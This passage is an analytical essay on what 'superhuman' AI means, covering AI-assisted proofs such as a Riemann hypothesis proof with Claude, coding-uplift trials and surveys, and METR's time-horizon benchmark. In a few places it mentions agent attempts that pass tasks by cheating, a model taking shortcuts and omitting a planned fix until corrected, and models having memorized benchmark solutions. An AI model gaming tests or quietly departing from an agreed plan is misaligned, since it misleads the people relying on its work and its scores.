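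The counterexample is a map of three variables with only 16 terms. It sends three different inputs to the same output, so the output doesn't determine the input. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, says that verifying the map is extremely quick but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find one like it. For a typical map of the same degree to qualify, 1,329 quantities would all have to equal zero, but the map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of its three polynomials. Restricting the coefficients to whole numbers between −12 and 12, as in the counterexample, would still leave about 10^503 maps to try.

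Mathematicians could probably have found the counterexample without brute force, although none did in 87 years. Within about a day of the announcement, someone had explained it geometrically using familiar ingredients. The explanation starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. The rest of the construction restricts this multiplication to three variables without losing that property, though Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why one step works.

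Matrix multiplication is a similar case. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that can multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write programs and repeatedly improves the best-scoring ones, found a method that uses 48. It works for matrices of complex numbers, and programmers can apply it to larger matrices by cutting them into blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix.

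That record had stood for 56 years, but an earlier episode makes it risky to conclude that people couldn't have broken it. In 2022 another DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, cut the number of multiplications for 5×5 grids from 98 to 96 in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat that with a conventional search program, which got the number down to 95. They started from AlphaTensor's solution, so their result doesn't show that people would have got there without the AI.

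AlphaEvolve's wider results are also within human reach. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a test of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. At four months each, the 23 improvements would take one expert less than eight years.

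Sometimes people are already close to a result when an AI reaches it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were already working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result. Their progress is evidence against the claim that no human could have solved the problem, though it is weaker evidence if they also relied on AI.

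### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest candidate is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a known result on a related problem. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof made with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis, and several separate programs checked the proof.

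People, including many of the best mathematicians, had tried for 167 years, and the million-dollar prize had been on offer since 2000. Their failure doesn't show whether a team of tens of thousands could have done it in ten more years.

The proof's length alone doesn't show that humans couldn't have written it. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean. If a person can write 50 lines a day, 220 days a year, writing that much would take one person about 1,550 years, or 155 people about ten years. Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 300,000 lines, which three people could write in ten years at the same pace.

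The hard part was finding the ideas, and some of those came from a human. According to Alpöge's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he directed the work towards combining two ideas that had appeared together in a much simpler problem, and found the setting in which to apply them. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge expected other mathematicians to "fall out of their chairs" at one of Claude's suggestions, which was to apply a transformation called the theta lift about √X times in a row for a calculation involving numbers up to X. For numbers up to a million, that is about 1,000 times.

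Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without the mathematician's guidance. If so, A in the test is the result of a mathematician and an AI working together. A can still exceed H, since people without AI might never have found the proof, but the ability then belongs to the pair.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If the proof had been correct, it would have shown that one person could match the result. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents found 293 false statements in the draft and showed that its argument relies on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. So no human has proved the hypothesis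 without AI, and it remains unknown whether one could have.

### Understanding a result afterwards

People may still be able to understand a result they could not have found, because following a proof is usually far easier than discovering it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers a weaker theorem that AI had proved by October, and human experts have unpacked that proof. They are at an earlier stage with the full Riemann proof. Soon after its release, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

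In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede treat this as a serious defect. They hold that a proof should contain ideas that mathematicians can grasp and share, so that each of them can in principle check it without trusting anyone else. Their argument is about what mathematics is for, not about whether the theorem is true or whether people could have proved it.

A confusing proof might just be badly written. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini needed 500 pages for a nearly complete proof that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version of the Riemann proof has about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge has bet that most of the material is unnecessary. By the end of November,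 several AI models directed by a mathematician had produced a 265-page explanation, and there was also a 73-page account that lists which steps are still taken on trust.

If experts come to understand all of it, that will be weak evidence that people could have found it. Every idea in it will be one that a human mind can hold, but people might never have thought of putting those ideas together. A result would be much more like algebra to a field mouse if experts still couldn't follow why it was true after years with a patient teacher. None of the cases here has met that description.

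### Should "superhuman" mean only this?

The best argument for reserving "superhuman" for what no human could do is that "faster" and "cheaper" already describe the other advantages. Unlike cost-adjusted parity, this strict meaning also doesn't depend on wages or prices. The distinction matters in practice too. If an AI is only faster, a competitor without AI can catch up by hiring more people, and a sceptic can check the AI's work by having people redo it. Neither is possible when the AI can do what no number of people could.

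The objection to the strict meaning is that nobody may ever be able to show that it applies, because that requires knowing how people would have done with resources they never had. Once an AI publishes a result, it is too late to test whether people would have found it themselves. A company could keep the result secret and pay a large team to look for it for ten years, but even if that team failed, a better one might have succeeded.

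Even an enormous proof doesn't show that no human could solve a problem. In 2016, three computer scientists used conventional software to solve a problem about colouring whole numbers. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and reading it would take about 28,000 working lives. But nobody has shown that a short proof doesn't exist, so a person might still find one.

The strict meaning could therefore exclude systems that people now call superhuman. Chess programs beat every human player, but no team of grandmasters has taken a year over each move against one. We don't know how well such a team would do, so we can't say the programs exceed H.

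We can check how much effort people put into a problem without solving it, which is a weaker claim than saying that no human could solve it. For the Riemann hypothesis, that effort was 167 years of work, the last 26 with a $1 million prize on offer. This gives a lower bound on how far an AI's solution is beyond people. A forecaster could also write a question about it, such as when AI will first solve a problem that has been open for 100 years.

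Such a record is more convincing if people chose the problem beforehand. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once. When a company can try thousands of open problems and publish its successes, some of the problems it solved may have happened to be easy for AI, with few serious attempts by people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that this explanation doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for.

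## Writing code and doing the whole job

Many software engineers now choose the approach themselves and have AI write most of the code, so whether AI is superhuman at their job depends on how much of the job we count. Coding, in the narrowest sense, is turning a clear request into working code. Software engineering also includes designing the program, deciding what to build first, and keeping old code working as the program changes. At an AI company, an engineering team also proposes research ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue.

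### How a 30-fold speedup becomes 1.9-fold

Suppose a project takes an engineer 100 hours, and half of that is coding. If AI makes coding 30 times faster, the 50 hours of coding shrink to 1 hour 40 minutes. The other 50 hours stay the same, so the project takes 51 hours 40 minutes, a speedup of about 1.9 times. Even if coding were instant, the project would only go twice as fast.

In general, if coding is a share p of the work and becomes s times faster,

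speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if AI did the coding instantly, coding would have to be about 97% of the work for the whole job to become 30 times faster. The other work can also grow. If the engineer has to spend 10 extra hours checking the AI's code, the speedup in the example falls from 1.9 times to 1.6 times.

The formula assumes that the project stays the same, but engineers who can produce code with almost no effort may choose projects that need more of it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, looked at what this could mean for Anthropic. The company reported that its staff merged (accepted into the shared code) 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding used to take half of their time and every project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work. Even if coding became instant,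 staff would have only twice as much time for the other work, so they could finish only twice as many projects and write twice as much code. To reach an eightfold rise, they must now be writing more code for each hour of other work.

Kwa estimates the value of that extra code with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each additional line is worth less than the one before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with anything else, 8 times as much code makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. By the same formula, an engineer whose coding became 30 times faster would be about 5.5 times as productive, because the engineer would still code for half the day and produce 30 times as much. The 1.9 figure applies to finishing a given project sooner, and the 5.5 figure applies if the engineer can find worthwhile uses for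 all that code.

Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. One problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold rise is really 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Another problem is that some of the code hardly matters. Kwa has seen METR staff use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

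### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Coding benchmarks also differ in how much of the job they test. SWE-bench Verified, which was the usual one from 2024, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. This is close to coding in the narrow sense, because people have already found the problem, described it and decided what counts as a solution.

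OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers stop relying on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of all the problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so an engineer who solved every problem correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, so a higher score could reflect memorization rather than better coding.

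The tests could be too lenient as well. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would refuse to merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what they could do.

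FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, and *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) describes a harder one released in October. More than 20 developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each one, they listed faults that would make them reject a change, along with other criteria that add to the score. A change with any of those faults scores zero.

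The requests leave out details, as requests from colleagues do. One might describe a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough engineer would fix both. Cognition contrasts these requests with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The task is to write a faster version of a software library, and its instructions list what the new version can omit, specify how it must treat unusual inputs, and require it to be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original.

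Models that score similarly on easier tasks can score very differently on harder ones. On FrontierCode 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 44.2%. On version 2.0, where the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison.

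A score of 49.1% means that maintainers would accept at least 49.1% of the model's changes, and possibly many more, because a rejected change scores zero and an accepted one can lose marks for smaller faults. The score doesn't show that human engineers would do better. Some of the original human changes might fail FrontierCode too, since the reference solution differs from the change the project merged in 80% of the tasks, and during one check an AI agent found a security flaw in the merged version. But the best model is still well short of full marks when it has to work from an informal request without anyone correcting it.

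Current models also have trouble with work outside a code repository. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Trials of coding uplift

Those benchmarks test AI working alone, whereas coding uplift includes whatever the engineer contributes. A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure uplift.

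METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the developers used tools from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

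In its February 2026 update, METR reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (an uplift of 1.22), and the 47 new developers finished in 4% less (1.04). Both confidence intervals include no effect, but METR believes the true uplift was probably higher than the results suggest, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

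Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The whole list takes 56 hours by hand and 38 with AI, an uplift of about 1.5. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no uplift.

METR had other difficulties. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken.

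METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, avoids most of these problems by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

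The 1.8 figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, not with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. The task also has an exact measure of success, the script's running time. Fable 5's advantage could be smaller in work where engineers first have to decide what counts as success.

### What staff report

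Surveys give higher figures. The AI Futures Project cites two from Anthropic. In the first, about Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the median answer was an uplift of 1.25. In the second, about Mythos Preview in April 2026, the geometric mean was 4. (A geometric mean multiplies the answers together and takes a root, which limits the effect of very large ones.)

The surveys asked different people and averaged their answers differently, so the difference between 1.25 and 4 doesn't reliably measure change over the seven months. The first covered the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second polled 130 people on the company's Slack. A third survey, about Opus 4.6, had only 16 respondents. Their estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8 and averaged 2.5. Leaving out one answer of 8 would lower that average to about 2.2.

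METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised the survey the report relied on for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that well-informed employees who have thought about the question would put the speedup of Anthropic's labour closer to 1.5x than 4x.

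Surveys and trials differ partly because people misjudge their own speed. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them slower. But even people who report their speed accurately can give a misleading idea of how much more they achieve. METR separates uplift on the tasks people would have done anyway, uplift on the tasks they do now that they have AI, and uplift in the value of their work.

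Suppose a researcher spends 38 hours of a 40-hour week on the usual work at the usual speed, and two hours having AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. All of this would have taken 78 hours without AI, so the researcher can accurately report being almost twice as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as three hours of the usual work, the week was just 2.5% more valuable than an ordinary one.

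METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked about both speed and value. The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on how METR worded the value question. Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 or more for value. METR could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates for value than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so those who did may not be typical.

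Surveys therefore probably overstate uplift, while the second METR trial probably understated it. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of coding uplift at leading AI companies for mid-2026 was a factor of 2, with 1.04 as something like a lower bound. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because it allows for the gains the trial missed without taking the reported fourfold gain at face value.

### The pace of a whole company

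Uplift for each engineer doesn't measure how much faster a company makes progress, because research also needs computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured that progress more directly. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

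Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

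METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it. If that estimate is right and the pace of progress has doubled, AI by itself has made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Kwa reached almost the same figure by starting from the amount of code and applying a rule suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If each researcher is 2.8 times as productive and computing power stays the same, research goes 1.77 times as fast. The match is partly luck, since both calculations depend on guesses and cover different months. Still, Kwa's calculation shows how one company could produce 8 times as much code, have researchers who are 2.8 times as productive, and improve its models only 1.8 times as fast.

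Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other AI developers. Anthropic had been slightly more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

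Even a doubling is far from AI doing the whole job. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

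### Engineers who no longer write code

Around the start of 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that the tool had written all of Cherny's contributions to its own code over the previous thirty days. One participant in an online discussion argued that if people like Cherny had stopped writing code themselves, superhuman coders clearly already existed.

Others replied that these engineers still chose the approach. One engineer wrote only about 1% of their code by hand, but had to tell Claude how to structure a program and stop it from taking shortcuts. Another described a program whose users sometimes lost their connection while the server was working on a task. After reconnecting, a user needed an update once the task had finished, but Claude kept planning to send it immediately, so the user would miss the result. The engineer thought of putting the update in the server's queue,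 behind the unfinished task. Claude wrote this into its plan but left it out of the code. When tests exposed the mistake, Claude made the server send an update after every task instead, and returned to the planned solution only after the engineer told it to reread the plan.

That was Opus 4.5, and newer models need less of this help. But more generally, giving up coding doesn't prove that AI is better at it, because engineers may do so to save time. Suppose an engineer could write a feature in four hours, or spend one hour instructing an AI and correcting its work. The engineer might choose the AI even if its code were slightly worse, because that leaves three hours for something else. Senior engineers give work to junior colleagues for the same reason. Engineers can also be wrong about how much time AI saves them, as the developers in the 2025 trial were.

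Cherny's example is good evidence that an engineer can get more done with AI than without it, and it supports a claim of cost-adjusted parity at coding in the narrow sense. The reply about choosing the approach doesn't refute that claim, because choosing the approach is part of software engineering rather than narrow coding. For the same reason, the example can't show that AI is superhuman at software engineering, no matter how little code Cherny types.

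The wider claim would need evidence from engineers who also stop giving directions. They would make an informal request, leave the design to the AI, and find that maintainers accepted its changes at least as often as those of a very good colleague. FrontierCode already tests models on informal requests. To compare models with people, its maintainers could also grade changes by skilled engineers against the same criteria, without knowing who wrote each change.

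## Task length as a measure of superhuman ability

Grading AI and human work side by side is slow, and each test covers only one kind of work. Forecasters often use a single number instead, the time horizon, which measures task length in hours of skilled human work. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The unit is easy to understand, but it is much less clear how long an AI's time horizon must be for the AI to count as superhuman.

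### How METR computes a horizon

The set of tasks that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest just under 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.
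2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours.
3. An AI agent attempts each task about six times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Reviewers check for attempts that passed by cheating.
4. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50% and 80%.

METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve. It can be written as

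chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours. If β is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 32-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

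When a model has a 50% success rate, its chance of success usually varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Some tasks also resemble each other, so METR gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. Sixteen tasks from one family together count as much as four unrelated ones.

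### What a horizon leaves out

An agent's score doesn't depend on how long the attempt takes or how much it costs. An agent that finishes an eight-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes all day. A horizon therefore can't establish cost-adjusted parity without separate data on time and money.

A time horizon depends only on whether an agent passes each task, so code that barely passes counts the same as code better than any human's. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people graded their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. A time horizon also can't measure an ability that no human has, because a task's length is the time a human takes to do it.

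A task counts as long only if people can't easily split it up. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them at once. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another problem.

Time horizons also depend on the type of task. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that horizons were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

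### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, the best models were close to the limit of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra added that, of 19 software tasks METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

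METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, compared with doubling about every seven months in Kwa and colleagues' original paper. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

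The models also usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. This is better evidence about quality than the 27-hour figure because it directly compares the models' results with those of humans.

The models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When they designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at hard-to-score work too, but hours are a poor measure of such tasks. A person might assess an argument in ten minutes or think about it for a year, and the longer assessment isn't always better.

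One likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers can run it on a huge number of coding problems because a computer can check the answers. They have no such check for whether a new research direction is promising. Kwa points out that this also affects METR's own tests, since any task a computer can grade is similar to the tasks developers train their models on.

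### How much the numbers depend on METR's choices

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's set have an expert's estimate instead of a usable measured time. Measured times are even scarcer for long tasks. When METR released the set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

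Even the measured times vary a lot from person to person. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four of it. Because of this noise, the longest estimates are likely to be partly too high, which could lead METR to overestimate the best models' 50% horizons. Its tentative correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a correction of zero or 60%.

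Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, it would probably take that person longer than that to finish. METR excludes such attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that including the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the bonus for speed also makes tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical person.

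ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ from one another. Horizons moved up or down by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how quickly the horizons grow. But if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test, the long tasks' lengths would be too short compared with the rest, and the true growth would be faster than METR estimated.

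The shape of the fitted curve can also affect the horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results with perfect ones on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better performance. Without the surprising failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

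Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's assumption that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. In data from 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The largest corrections are for models from around the time of GPT-4, and the new curve nearly coincides with METR's for the strongest systems. But Nguyen and Fithian caution that the rise in difficulty with task length could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day, which would change what another doubling of task length means.

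### Work that is easy to check

The choice of tasks can matter more than any of these corrections. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Ryan Greenblatt, covers software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt estimates that the 50% horizon on these tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's. For Opus 4.6, that would be about 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks. Greenblatt's own range for the best public models in March 2026 was from a month to several years, if the AI could spend about as much as it would cost to have humans do the work.

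An agent can write many tests for such a task, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat. A bad early decision does little damage if the tests expose it later. Without good tests, the agent may not notice the mistake, and everything it does afterwards may depend on it.

Greenblatt gave AI agents two projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years. After one or two hours of written guidance and some later reminders, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result beat or nearly beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code. On a difficult AI research task, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas and deciding which ones deserved more time.

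A long horizon doesn't always mean reliable work. For the easy-to-check projects, Greenblatt expected 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but 90% horizons of only hours or days.

Horizons may be much shorter on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt put the 50% horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a third to a half of METR's figure. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is far bigger at 80% reliability, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. METR-style horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models in September, Naam estimated a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, while the internal figures come to about 12 and 9 minutes.

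Part of the disagreement comes from the different success rates. Suppose β is 1 on METR's tasks and 0.5 on internal ones, because internal tasks vary more. If the 50% horizons then differ by a factor of 2.5, the 80% horizons differ by a factor of 10. Much of Naam's gap remains unexplained. Naam also had to estimate the METR-style horizons from another index of AI ability, which adds error.

Another possible explanation is that some internal tasks are impossible. If a quarter of the tasks that staff give a model were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed at most 75% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon. Naam's comparison is good evidence that METR's figures don't apply directly to ordinary work, but weaker evidence about how far the models are behind people, because it doesn't include a human success rate on the same tasks.

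### The humans' own horizon

METR's human baseliners had a 50% horizon of only about 90 minutes when scored in the same way as the AI systems, even though task lengths are based on human completion times and some exceed a day. This can happen because a task's length is based only on successful attempts, while a horizon also counts failures. If ten people try a task and four succeed, in about four hours each, the task's length is four hours, but the human success rate is 40%, so this group's 50% horizon is probably below four hours.

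If superhuman means beating this score, the threshold is 90 minutes. OpenAI's o3 had about that horizon in April 2025, and GPT-5 passed it that August. However, 90 minutes is a poor estimate of what human professionals can do. Baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with ability. Software companies regularly complete projects that take months, and their engineers know the code, can ask colleagues for help and have a strong reason not to give up.

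### The horizon a superhuman coder would need

Lifland and Jurkovic had to choose a much higher threshold for their forecast of the superhuman coder (SC). Lifland's median was an 80% horizon of 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 to 4,000 hours (two working years). They handled the SC's speed and cost separately, so these figures cover only the difficulty of the work.

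The two medians differ by a factor of 80, or more than six doublings. Lifland's interval alone covers nearly 14 doublings. Even if the forecasters had known exactly how fast horizons were growing, they would still have been very unsure what result on METR's test would show that an AI could do all of a company's coding.

Much of Lifland's figure comes from converting real work into METR's units. Lifland thought an SC would need a horizon of about six months on real tasks, with an interval from one week to 12 years, if the best humans set the times under strong incentives. Lifland's figure for METR's tasks is 20 times as long. METR's baseliners are slower than top engineers at an AI company, so the same work takes longer on METR's scale. METR's tasks are also tidier than real ones, so a model may need to do very long test tasks before it can handle much shorter real ones.

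The required success rate was also a judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic thought a rate somewhat below 50% would be enough if an AI's skills were as even as those of a company's whole engineering staff, since human engineers also fail at some tasks. The AI systems of 2025 were so uneven that the right rate might have been above 90%. They chose 80% because they expected an SC to be more even than those systems, and because METR already published 80% horizons.

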